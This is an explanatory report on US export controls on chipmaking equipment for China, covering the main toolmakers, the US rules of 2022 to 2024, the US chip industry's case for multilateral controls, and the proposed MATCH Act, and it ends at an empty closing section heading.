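# The US semiconductor industry's case for multilateral rather than unilateral export controls

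## Who makes chipmaking equipment and how US export rules reach them

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep China from making advanced computer chips, and much of the effort has focused on chipmaking machines. American companies lead in several types of machine, but Dutch and Japanese companies make them too. The US chip industry has therefore argued that Washington should restrict these sales jointly with the other producing countries, because a rule that binds only US firms sends orders to their competitors. The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026, when a bill on the subject, the MATCH Act, was pending in Congress. The strength of the industry's argument depends on who sells the machines and whom each US rule binds.

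### The five toolmakers

A chip begins as part of a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, which goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines in a factory, or fab. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Etching machines cut material away, deposition machines add new films, and inspection machines measure the result and look for defects. According to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a think-tank briefing, this equipment accounts for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, and a single machine can cost from $5 million to nearly $400 million.

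Five companies sell most of the world's chipmaking equipment. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected data from all five for a 2025 report and estimated their share of the world market at 80–85%. It divided their combined 2024 revenue, $97.5 billion, by $117.1 billion for the whole market. The estimate is rough because the companies' fiscal years differ and their revenue includes services.

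| Company | Home | Main products | Rivals among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | Most types of tool, but not lithography | Lam, KLA, Tokyo Electron |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating and developing, etching, deposition, cleaning | Applied Materials, Lam, KLA |
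| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography | None in its main line |

Tokyo Electron competes with all three American companies. ASML competes with US companies only in its smaller product lines. It holds about 83% of the lithography market and is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the most advanced chips require. Its nearest lithography competitors, Canon and Nikon, are Japanese and sell mostly machines for older kinds of chip. Because no American firm competes for lithography orders, a US-only rule cannot shift those orders from an American firm to ASML. In etching, deposition, cleaning and parts of inspection, by contrast, a Chinese customer that loses its American supplier may be able to turn to a Japanese one.

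### Controls by one country, by a few, or by nearly all

An export control is unilateral when one country imposes it alone, plurilateral when a small group of key producing countries agrees on it, and multilateral when all or nearly all producing countries adopt it, usually through a standing regime. The regime for chipmaking equipment is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that in 1996 succeeded the Cold War committee restricting trade with the Soviet bloc. China is not a member. Members keep a common list of "dual-use" goods, which are civilian goods with military uses, and each enforces it through its own law. The US chip companies' trade body, SIA (2022), told the US Commerce Department that most of the chip-related items controlled by multilateral regimes are on the Wassenaar list.

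Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list requires the consent of every member. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, report that the chance to add items usually comes once a year and that a new entry can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Russia's membership has made conditions unfavourable, and the European Commission has complained that Russia blocked controls on emerging technologies. The founding document also forbids measures directed against any one state or group of states, so Wassenaar could not adopt a China-only rule even if Russia left. The United States, acting alone, wrote its first broad set of chip rules and expanded it twice within 26 months.

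Members of a multilateral export control regime agree on which goods need a licence, but each government decides which licences to grant. Allen and Goldston point out that an EU government may approve every application it receives. Sellers in different countries can therefore get different decisions under the same multilateral control.

### Five instruments and one etching tool

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules. Its authority mostly depends on the item. It covers goods in the United States, US-made goods anywhere, and some foreign goods with US inputs.

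Suppose a Chinese factory makes processors at the 7-nanometre level (smaller numbers mean denser, more advanced chips) and belongs to a company that BIS has singled out for restrictions. The factory wants an etching tool that works equally well for older and advanced chips. A US toolmaker offers to ship one from California, and Tokyo Electron offers an equivalent from Japan.

BIS's oldest instrument, the Commerce Control List, describes items by their technical features. A listed item needs a licence for the destinations that BIS names, whoever the buyer is. For China as a whole, BIS lists only tools that serve advanced production. The House Select Committee on the CCP counted more than three dozen of them. The US list applies to the California seller. Japan and the Netherlands have their own lists, which they widened in 2023 to cover some of the same equipment. If the etching tool were a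 specialised advanced model on both the US and Japanese lists, each seller would need a licence from its own government. The US government presumes that it will deny the licence, which makes the requirement close to a ban, while Japan reportedly has no such presumption. The all-purpose tool in the example is not on the country-wide lists, so either company could sell it without a licence to an unrestricted Chinese factory making older chips.

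The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports of US-controlled items need a licence, including items that could otherwise go to China freely. In the example, once the buyer is listed, the California seller has to apply to BIS, but Tokyo Electron, shipping a Japanese-made tool from Japan, does not. Sales to listed organisations can still go ahead. BIS listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020, but applied a presumption of denial only to tools "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below. One toolmaker then filed 196 applications over four years to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22, and left the rest pending or returned them without a decision.

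Neither ally has a full equivalent. The European Union has no such list, and Japan's covers organisations tied to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. In March 2025, Allen and Goldston knew of no ally that had publicly placed such controls on Chinese chip firms. Later that year, the House committee reported that the Netherlands and Japan restricted some specified tools by customer, but that no ally had matched the US restrictions on all tools and services.

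End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. The US versions dealt with weapons of mass destruction until 2022, when BIS extended them to Chinese factories making advanced chips. It defined these as processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres and below, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 or more layers. A US seller needs a licence to knowingly supply such a factory with almost anything, including goods on no control list. The California etching tool would therefore need one even if the factory's owner were not on the Entity List. The Japanese tool would not, because Japan's end-use controls cover only weapons of mass destruction and military applications. BIS also created an end-use control on items for Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment, which affects American component makers.

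These controls are strictly written, but how well they work depends on how well the seller knows its customer. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites industry sources who said that Chinese chipmakers had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive US exporters.

The US-persons rule restricts people and companies rather than goods. US citizens, residents and companies need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when every item involved is foreign. BIS reasoned that such support could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, a view US allies do not share. The rule matters because chipmaking tools need installation, repair and regular servicing. It covers the whole of the California company, but at Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, it covers only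 any Americans on staff. Tokyo Electron could therefore sell the etching tool but would have to send engineers who are not US persons to service it. ASML faced the same problem in October 2022, when it reportedly told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule, according to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*.

Only the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) lets BIS claim authority over the Japanese tool itself. The rule extends US licensing to foreign-made goods that are produced with US technology, software or equipment, or that contain parts made that way. The United States used it in 2020 to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips designed by Huawei, on the ground that TSMC's factories relied on US machines. In December 2024 BIS applied this reasoning to the chips inside chipmaking tools. An etching tool made in Japan has chips in its electronics, and the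 factory that made those chips almost certainly used at least one American machine. The tool therefore contains a product of US technology, and BIS can require a licence for it. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS told exporters to treat even a single chip in a covered tool as a warning sign that the rule applies. CSIS observed that this could conceivably cover all chipmaking equipment made by any company in the world.

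BIS wrote two versions of the new rule. One covers the specialised advanced tools when they are sent to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covers a much longer list of equipment, including all-purpose tools, when it is sent to marked companies on the Entity List. BIS cited "foreign availability concerns" as a reason for the longer list. Foreign availability means that a supplier outside the control offers a comparable product.

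It then left out the most important foreign suppliers. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries whose exports are largely exempt from the new requirements, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The etching tool that Tokyo Electron ships from Japan to the listed factory therefore still needs no US licence.

The exemption depends on where the shipment starts as well as who sends it. If Tokyo Electron shipped from a plant in Malaysia, it would need a US licence for the specialised advanced tools, and for one category of all-purpose equipment if the buyer was a marked company. An American toolmaker shipping from Malaysia to the same buyer would need a licence for several more categories, because the United States is not on its own list of 33. The rule stopped American firms from using foreign factories to serve China, but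 left the Japanese firm free to do so from its factory at home.

To sell the all-purpose etching tool to the restricted factory, the California seller needs a licence under the Entity List and the end-use control, and the US-persons rule also restricts its service work. The Japanese seller must keep its American employees off the job and is otherwise subject to Japanese law.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

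These instruments came into force in three rounds. BIS announced the first on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). That round restricted advanced chips and certain chipmaking tools, created the end-use controls on advanced fabs and toolmaking, and extended the US-persons rule to chip production from 12 October. In October 2023 BIS added more types of tool to the list, extended the equipment controls beyond China to Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and tightened the thresholds for chips. The third round, on 2 December 2024, added the two new versions of the FDPR and controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. The law firm Morgan Lewis counted 24 newly controlled types of equipment, three types of software and 140 additions to the Entity List in *Commerce Significantly Expands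 Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

BIS issued the main rules in all three rounds as "interim final" rules, which it can enforce before the public comment period ends. *Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, says the bureau did this partly because advance notice would have let buyers stockpile. As a result, companies' formal comments usually arrived after a rule had taken effect.

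### SIA and SEMI

Many of those comments came from two trade associations. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents US chip companies and called itself "the voice of the U.S. semiconductor industry" in a filing to BIS (SIA, 2025). The controls on chips affect these companies, and those with factories also buy equipment from the five toolmakers.

SEMI represents the equipment supply chain worldwide, from large toolmakers to suppliers of parts and materials. The House committee's estimate takes its market total from SEMI. ASML and Tokyo Electron take part in SEMI alongside the American toolmakers, so when it comments on a US-only rule, it represents both the companies bound by the rule and those that could gain the business they lose.

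## The industry's case for common controls

Objections to unilateral export controls predate the dispute over China. *Finding Common Ground*, a 1991 report by the US National Academies, attributed almost all the economic harm of American export controls to the parts the US imposed alone. The chip industry revived the argument in 2020, when the Commerce Department was drafting rules against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

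The draft rules would have required foreign factories to get a US licence before using American tools to make chips for Huawei. SEMI (March 2020) warned that this could affect more than $21 billion of US equipment sales. It reached that figure by multiplying the forecast equipment market outside the United States, about $53 billion, by the American share of roughly 40%. The figure is an upper limit, because it includes all the tools US companies expected to sell to factories abroad, whether or not those factories worked for Huawei. In an August 2020 statement, SEMI said that a narrower rule issued in May had already cost $17 million by mid-July in sales of US-made items to firms with no connection to Huawei.

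In January 2021 SEMI's president, Ajit Manocha, wrote to Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's nominee for commerce secretary. He asked for controls shared by "all major producing nations", which would create a "level playing field". According to SEMI's account, an appendix charted the main types of chipmaking equipment and materials, nearly all of which had competitive non-US alternatives. Because a handful of countries make most of these products, Manocha proposed a plurilateral regime. He also wrote that foreign competitors were increasingly marketing their goods as "free from US export controls" (Taipei Times, 2021).

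On its policy page, *Trade & Export Control*, SEMI still calls for narrow, multilateral controls. SIA explained the reasoning at greater length in its filings with BIS.

### How a unilateral control is supposed to backfire

The industry argues that an export control denies a Chinese factory nothing if the factory can buy a comparable machine from a company the control doesn't cover. In its January 2023 response to the October 2022 rules, SIA said that foreign companies could already supply most of what American companies no longer could, or would eventually be able to. In its January 2024 filing, SIA wrote that companies from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and the Netherlands could still sell equipment to advanced Chinese factories and service it, while American companies could do neither. The exception was the specialised tools that Japan and the Netherlands had also restricted.

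The lost order then becomes a rival's income, and the rival spends part of it on research. American chip companies make more than 80% of their sales abroad and spend about 18% of revenue on research and development, according to SIA's November 2020 filing. SIA therefore expects a lost sale to weaken the next generation of American products and strengthen competing ones. In 2024 it wrote that rivals invest every dollar they earn from unilateral controls in research. The industry's own figures do not support that claim. The 2020 filing quotes a consultancy's estimate that chip companies outside the United States spend 7–14% of revenue on research. If toolmakers are similar, each diverted dollar adds perhaps 10 cents to a rival's research budget.

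SIA also expects losses among customers that no rule targets. The October 2022 rules brought the number of foreign direct product rules to nine, and to find out whether one applies, a company may have to learn how another company's factory equipment was designed. SIA told BIS that many companies would rather avoid American parts than risk "tainting" their own products, and that they also worry about future restrictions. SIA thought this psychological effect might far exceed the direct effect of the rules. SEMI's $17 million is a small, early example. Common controls would help only in part, because Japan's adoption of the same rules would not make them easier for a customer in Germany to understand.

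SIA argues that the FDPR makes this worse over time, because foreign companies can escape it by removing American technology, software and equipment. In its July 2020 filing, SIA said that a foreign chipmaker could buy non-American tools where they exist and pay for their development where they do not. SIA expected this to be slow, because US companies lead in design software and several types of tool. In 2023 it accepted that the FDPR "somewhat" narrowed the gap between American and foreign sellers in the meantime.

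SIA has not always applied this reasoning consistently. In its July 2020 filing, it asked BIS to consider extending US controls to comparable foreign-made goods if extensive efforts to persuade allies failed. That would have immediately put American and foreign sellers on the same footing, but it would also have expanded the jurisdiction that SIA said was driving customers away. By January 2023, its fallback was licences for American sellers instead.

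The last part of the argument concerns restrictions on servicing machines already installed in China. A factory that cannot rely on its American supplier for parts and engineers has a reason to replace the supplier's tools. SIA wrote in 2024 that the restrictions were pushing Chinese producers of older chips toward Chinese equipment, which neither the United States nor its allies can regulate. The restrictions formally apply only to advanced production, but they presumably affect these producers because some also make advanced chips or expect to come under the rules later.

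SIA also argued that controls give Chinese toolmakers little reason to invest heavily in replacements if they cover only the most advanced tools, which have few buyers. Extending the controls to ordinary tools makes that investment profitable by opening a much larger home market to Chinese toolmakers, whose products need only be "good enough" rather than equal to the American ones.

The worry about Chinese toolmakers is separate from the complaint about Japanese and Dutch rivals, and common controls do not resolve it. If Tokyo Electron also had to stop servicing its machines, a Chinese factory would have one fewer foreign supplier and more reason to buy Chinese tools. This worry is an argument for narrower controls. SIA and SEMI usually ask for controls that are both narrow and multilateral, but the reasons for the two requests are different.

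### An invented order for $100 million

Suppose a Chinese factory wants to buy equipment from an American toolmaker, and the US government forbids the sale. The outcome depends on whether a company in an allied country makes a close substitute and whether that country also forbids the sale.

| | US control alone | Common control |
|---|---|---|
| **Close substitute from an allied country** | US seller loses $100 million; rival gains $100 million; factory gets its tool | US seller loses $100 million; rival gains nothing; factory goes without |
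| **No substitute** | US seller loses $100 million; nobody gains; factory goes without | The same |

If a foreign rival sells a close substitute, a unilateral control does all the harm that SIA describes and no good. When $100 million in sales moves from an American company to the rival, and both spend 15% of revenue on research, the American research budget shrinks by $15 million and the rival's grows by the same amount. A unilateral control works when there is no substitute, and allied help then adds nothing for now.

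The American seller loses $100 million in all four cases. A common control does not recover the order, but it keeps a competitor from profiting and means that the lost sale achieves some denial. A company that cares mainly about revenue would do better with a licence to sell, which is relevant to what SIA later requested.

When no substitute exists yet, the advantage of a common control depends on how soon allied and Chinese companies could develop one. Suppose the factory wants one such machine every year, an allied rival could develop its own version in three years, and a Chinese company could do so in eight. A US control alone would deny the factory three machines, after which the rival would collect $100 million a year, while a common control would deny it eight. The American company would lose $800 million over the eight years either way. If the allied rival also needed eight years,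 the two policies would have the same result.

So the case against any unilateral rule depends on how quickly the machine it covers could be replaced. SIA's general estimate in 2023 was that some items could be replaced "overnight" and that others would take many years or longer. A rule covering items that take years to replace could be effective for a long time before it began to fail.

### A Chinese etching tool

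BIS once investigated and confirmed such a claim about chipmaking equipment. In July 2014 SEMI told the bureau that a class of plasma etching tools, then controlled through the Wassenaar Arrangement, was available from a Chinese maker. BIS consulted other agencies and exporters, and visited the Chinese maker and a chip factory using one of its machines. In February 2015 the under secretary in charge of BIS announced in the Federal Register (2015) that China could get such tools from a non-US source in sufficient quantity and comparable quality, so the control could no longer achieve its purpose.

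BIS first made the tools eligible for a licence exception for civil customers in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). The Wassenaar members then agreed in December 2015 to drop the control, and BIS removed it from the US list in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016).

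The episode shows that a rival's product can make a control ineffective and that officials can check whether it has, which supports the industry's argument about substitution. It gives less support to the argument for acting together, because the control that failed was already multilateral. The substitute came from China, which no agreement among Wassenaar members could bind, and the remedy was to lift the restriction. The episode also took place more than seven years before the October 2022 rules, so at least some of China's progress in etching did not result from them.

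### The 2018 Act

SIA argues that the law also supports its position. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS works, Congress stated that multilateral controls are the most effective kind. It added that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective at keeping those items from buyers, and that the government should limit unilateral controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. Congress also required continuing evaluation of controls to avoid damage to American leadership in science and manufacturing.

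SIA relies most on a provision about end-use controls. When the president imposes them, he must "seek to secure the cooperation of other governments" in adopting consistent controls, "to the extent possible". On this basis, SIA told BIS in 2023 and 2024 that alignment was a statutory requirement.

The Act requires the president only to seek allies' cooperation, and does not invalidate a control if they refuse. SIA acknowledged in November 2020 that the Act discourages unilateral controls without prohibiting them. Under the section on "emerging and foundational" technologies, if a multilateral regime has not adopted a US control within three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping it. SIA wanted BIS to withdraw such controls automatically unless it could show a compelling reason to keep them. But BIS said it had not issued the October 2022 rules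 under that section.

BIS answered the legal objection in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It said the Act allows action before a multilateral agreement where national security warrants it, and that it was imposing the equipment controls "in anticipation of formal multilateral regime adoption". This is a fair reading of the Act, but BIS had weak grounds for expecting formal adoption, given Russia's veto.

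### Satellites and machine tools

SIA points to other industries, mainly commercial satellites, as evidence of what unilateral controls do over a decade or more. In the late 1990s, after an apparent export violation, Congress put all commercial satellite technology, however ordinary, under the rules for weapons. SIA's November 2020 filing cites a 2011 report in which the Defense and State departments said the untailored controls helped speed the American industry's loss of market share. According to SatNews (2009), Marion Blakey, head of the Aerospace Industries Association, told a House subcommittee that the US share of the satellite export market fell from about 70% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

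SIA mentions machine tools only briefly, in 2024, as a case that may hold lessons. Others make stronger claims about it. According to an essay from CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Soviet Union used imported machine tools to make quieter submarine propellers in the 1980s, and the tighter US controls that followed drove American toolmakers out of business.

*Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008), a study for the Pentagon, examined industry-wide data on satellites and machine tools and found no compelling case that US controls explained the lost market share. Foreign competitors had improved, and both industries are cyclical. The machine-tool companies had also chosen in the 1980s to concentrate on American carmakers and leave other business to foreign firms. The semiconductor and equipment companies in the study reported no significant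 lost sales from the controls then in force.

The same study gives the industry some support, though. Van Atta and colleagues warned that market data would miss slower changes. They found companies moving research abroad to keep it clear of the US weapons rules known as ITAR, and satellite suppliers advertising components as "ITAR free". This closely resembles the sales pitch that Manocha described in 2021. The precedents therefore make design-out believable, but they do not show how large the effect would be. The satellite controls were also far broader than the chip rules. They applied to exports worldwide, so a buyer in France had the same reason to avoid American parts as a buyer in China.

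### What SIA asked for

SIA set out its fullest plan for common controls in November 2020. It wanted the US government to write an unclassified account of the threat and take it to other key governments. SIA named Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom as essential. Once the governments agreed on the threat, technical experts would choose the items to control, and the group would take its list to the Wassenaar Arrangement. If Wassenaar refused or took too long, the smaller group would go ahead under its members' own laws. Members would share information about licence applications so that none approved a sale that another had refused.

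SIA opposed any deadline after which the United States would act alone. It reasoned that allies would wait for the deadline to pass and let their companies take the sales that American companies had to give up. It also asked BIS to hold back new controls until others had agreed to them, except in an emergency. But without a deadline, an ally whose companies are selling freely also has no reason to hurry, a weakness SIA did not address.

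The allies' laws were another obstacle, and SIA's account of them changed. In January 2022 it published a survey of export control powers in ten countries and regions. WorldECR's *US semiconductor association calls for international cooperation on export controls* (2022) reported SIA's finding that none of the foreign governments could create general end-use controls on unlisted items for reasons unrelated to weapons proliferation. A year later SIA told BIS that allies in many cases already had the authority, and cited Dutch and Japanese "catch-all" provisions. The two statements are compatible only if allies accept that advanced chip production contributes to weapons of mass destruction, which they had not.

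The January 2023 filing asked BIS to do everything possible to persuade allies to match the end-use controls and the US-persons rule. A year later SIA broke alignment into five parts:

- the same list of controlled items
- the same licence exceptions
- the same licensing policy
- the same end-user and end-use controls
- a "no undercut" rule, so that one government does not license what another has denied.

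If allies would not agree to common controls, SIA wanted the US government to license some exports to China. Its 2023 filing proposed a temporary policy allowing American companies to supply goods and services for civil uses in China whenever foreign companies could readily provide substitutes of similar quality and in similar quantity. SIA had made a similar request in July 2020, when it asked BIS to confirm that it would license non-sensitive items that were clearly available from foreign suppliers.

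On its own, this fallback is a request to sell more to China. It appears in filings that are mostly about making controls effective, yet it would loosen them where diplomacy had failed. SIA replies that Chinese factories already get what Washington meant to deny them, so loosening the controls would change only which companies get paid.

That reply is sound when the substitute is equivalent and the foreign supplier can meet the whole demand. If a Japanese company can deliver ten machines and Chinese factories want fifteen, American licences add five machines to China's capacity. The burden of proof therefore matters. SIA proposed in November 2020 that a technology should be exempt from new unilateral controls if a company could name a foreign competitor and reasonably support the claim, and that BIS should have to show that an item was exclusively American. The etching investigation of 2014–15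 took nearly seven months and a trip to China to cover one class of tool. The condition about civil use is also hard to rely on, because BIS justified the rules partly by China's policy of blurring the line between commercial and military work.

BIS nevertheless moved some way toward the request in October 2023, when it decided to consider in licence reviews whether a foreign product could replace the American one. According to SIA, BIS would switch from presuming denial to presuming approval if the applicant showed that a foreign-made item performed the same function.

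SIA thanked BIS for the attempt but said it would not work. It argued that American companies would still have to prepare thousands of applications, some of which could wait years for an answer, while their competitors needed no US licence, and that customers would notice the difference. SIA also called the end-use controls and the ban on American support "arguably unnecessary" now that BIS had listed the most advanced tools. In the same filing, it asked every participating government to adopt the same end-use controls, which governments could do by all imposing the American restrictions or by all having none.

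## How Washington and its allies responded, from the 2022 rules to the MATCH Act

US officials conceded the industry's main point when they announced the October 2022 rules, before any ally had promised to adopt similar controls. One official told reporters, according to Reuters, that the controls would lose effectiveness over time if other countries did not join, and that American technology leadership could suffer if foreign competitors faced no similar limits.

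The administration acted alone because it thought delay would do more harm. A Wassenaar listing could take years and needed Russia's consent, and Chinese factories could have kept buying in the meantime. Officials also expected allies to join soon. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said later that October that he expected a deal with them in the near term.

By acting first, the United States made that deal harder to reach in one respect. Once American firms could no longer supply an advanced Chinese factory, foreign competitors could win its orders more easily, and any government that joined the controls would be asking its own companies to give those orders up.

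### The understanding of January 2023

Officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023. They did not publish it, so the best evidence of its contents is what Japan and the Netherlands did next.

Japan announced in March that it would require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection. Its rule took effect in July. The Dutch rule followed in September and covered some deposition tools and ASML's more advanced immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print through a film of water to get finer patterns. ASML had never shipped its EUV machines to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), so immersion machines were the best lithography tools that Chinese factories could buy. Both rules described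 machines by their technical features, and neither named China as the target.

This narrowed the gap only for specialised tools. Neither government adopted end-use or entity rules as broad as the American ones, or an equivalent of the US ban on servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs.

### Lobbying over the next two rounds

BIS tightened its rules on 17 October 2023. SIA (2023) replied the same day that "overly broad, unilateral controls" risked harming the US industry without advancing security, because they encouraged customers to look elsewhere. It urged the administration to coordinate more closely with allies. SEMI (2023), whose members include foreign toolmakers, also mentioned the risks of unilateral controls but asked for no particular change. It promised to keep telling the administration about the effects on the supply chain.

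In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, had told US officials in a series of meetings that the policy was backfiring. They said it was hurting American companies and not slowing China as much as the government had hoped. At the time, the administration was warning allies that it might apply the FDPR to their companies' products if they did not tighten their own rules. The toolmakers opposed this too, fearing that Japan and the Netherlands would become defiant and stop cooperating.

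The two positions are compatible. A US licence requirement on Japanese tools helps an American toolmaker only if it remains effective. If Tokyo obstructed it, or Tokyo Electron began replacing its American parts, the American company would still lose the sale and face a more independent rival. But ruling out the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) left the administration with little besides persuasion, and the allies saw little reason to change policy a few months before a US presidential election.

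Two Democrats from California, where all three toolmakers have their headquarters, wanted more pressure. In a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published in August, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla told Estevez that they supported targeted controls but that the US rules remained out of line with those of Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. They asked BIS to do three things:

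- use "all forms of leverage" to bring allies' controls into line
- brief them on how it measured whether the existing controls worked
- pause new unilateral controls until it had shown that these would not damage US competitiveness.

They also offered to support tariffs on allied products that compete with American ones in the US market.

Lofgren and Padilla wrote that none of the companies they had spoken to was asking to re-enter the Chinese market. They presumably meant the restricted part of it, since American toolmakers were still supplying Chinese factories that make older chips. Even so, their account differs from SIA's position in January 2023, when it asked, as a fallback, for licences to sell some items to China.

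BIS continued to add controls. Its December 2024 rule extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chipmaking tools but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, after months of talks with both governments. In effect, Washington claimed the power to license Japanese and Dutch tools but let the two governments control them under their own laws. This kept their cooperation but left open the gap between US and allied controls that the industry complained about most.

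The exemption matched what the three toolmakers had asked for in the summer, but this is weak evidence that they secured it, because the Dutch and Japanese governments wanted the same thing and had more to bargain with. The industry got little in response to its wider request for common controls.

### The case for compulsion

In 2025 the argument for compelling allies gained support in Congress. That autumn, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended that the United States align its controls with those of its allies and use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) if they refused. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, argued for compulsion in testimony to Congress in November.

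That case starts from the industry's own premise that foreign tools can defeat American controls. If a Japanese tool does so, a US licence requirement on that tool repairs the control without waiting for Japan to pass a new law. By then, nearly three years of persuasion since the January 2023 understanding had not closed the gap between US and allied controls. Delay also gives a foreign toolmaker that expects to come under the FDPR time to replace its American technology.

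ASML's older immersion machines offer a small precedent. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over some models that the Dutch rule had left out, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licenses for two such models, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington. Supporters of compulsion can point out that the Dutch rule followed the American claim, though the Dutch can reply that they were taking back a decision that belonged to them. The Netherlands kept cooperating, which counts somewhat against the toolmakers' fear, but two models from one company are a mild test of it.

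### What the MATCH Act would require

On 2 April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which would make this recommendation a legal duty. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists five Republicans and five Democrats as original cosponsors in the House. One was John Moolenaar, the chairman of the select committee that made the recommendation.

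As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would require BIS and the State Department, on enactment, to start asking allied producing countries to adopt two kinds of control. The first is a nationwide licence requirement, with a policy of denial, on key chipmaking tools for China and a few other countries. The second is a similar requirement on everything sold to particular Chinese facilities, and on servicing there. The agencies would have to list the tools and facilities within 60 days, and brief Congress within 90 days on progress and possible incentives for allies.

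After 150 days the agencies must either certify that every allied producer country has adopted the controls or name those that have not. The United States must then impose the controls on tools from any named country, either by claiming jurisdiction over the tools or by restricting the American components inside them. The agencies can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete and verifiable steps. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or on 28 August with the full extension.

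If an ally aligns later, the US can lift its controls on that ally's exports, but the agencies must restore them if the ally falls out of alignment. The House text expires after five years.

The bill answers each of the four differences that Lofgren and Padilla had listed in 2024.

| Difference in August 2024 | House bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| Allies had no comparable entity list or end-use rules | Licences for all items going to advanced Chinese fabs, and to any site linked to companies such as SMIC and Huawei or to Chinese toolmakers |
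| Allies licensed more leniently | A policy of denial everywhere |
| Lists of key tools did not fully match | The same tools controlled nationwide, including every immersion DUV machine |
| Only the US had controls on memory chips and the tools for them | Advanced memory fabs covered on the same terms as other advanced fabs |

The bill would end the exemption for the all-purpose Japanese etching tool bound for a restricted 7-nanometre factory. Japan would have to block the sale, or the United States would claim the power to do so.

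The bill also introduces a new test for nationwide controls, which covers a tool if no country of concern makes a comparable one in high volume. A Chinese substitute can therefore release a tool from the nationwide control, as one did for plasma etching tools in 2015, but a Japanese or Dutch substitute cannot. This makes sense if allies are bound by the same rule, because only Chinese supply would then defeat it. According to an unsigned comparison, *S.4281 · H.R.8170 · 119th Congress*, the Senate version covers a tool if China cannot meet 75% of its own demand. The comparison also says that the Senate bill is narrower in scope and gives allies more time, but is permanent.

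SIA opposed deadlines in 2020 because it expected allies to wait them out. The MATCH Act weakens the incentive to wait, because an ally that does so comes under US controls. The ally's companies could still sell during the 150 to 240 days before the deadline, and Chinese factories would have a strong reason to stockpile. Before the agencies can extend the deadline, the bill requires them to report what they have done about stockpiling.

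### Whose bill it is

*Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Senator Andy Kim's office, promised to "level the global playing field" for American technology. SEMI's president had asked for a level playing field in 2021, and SIA did the same in 2023. The sponsors and the trade associations described the problem in the same way, but this does not show that the associations or the toolmakers wanted this remedy.

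Their interests may be mixed. In 2024 the three toolmakers opposed applying the FDPR to allies, which the bill would make mandatory if diplomacy failed. The bill would also widen the controls on American tools whatever the allies did, so US companies would lose some sales they can still make. SIA did oppose another bill that later joined the same legislative package, the Chip Security Act, but it objected to that bill's "blanket mandates" for untested security features on chips, which have no bearing on allied toolmakers (SIA, 2026).

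Industry pressure is easier to trace in one provision of the bill. As introduced, the bill would have put every cryogenic etching tool under the nationwide controls. These machines cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures and are useful for making storage memory with many layers. Lawmakers removed the nationwide ban on them after the industry objected. The sequence suggests that lobbying narrowed the bill, but the request for common controls played no evident part.

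Stanciuc reports that support for the bill later grew in Washington after news stories on a separate matter linked Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia designs AI chips and makes no chipmaking equipment.

### The objections from The Hague and Brussels

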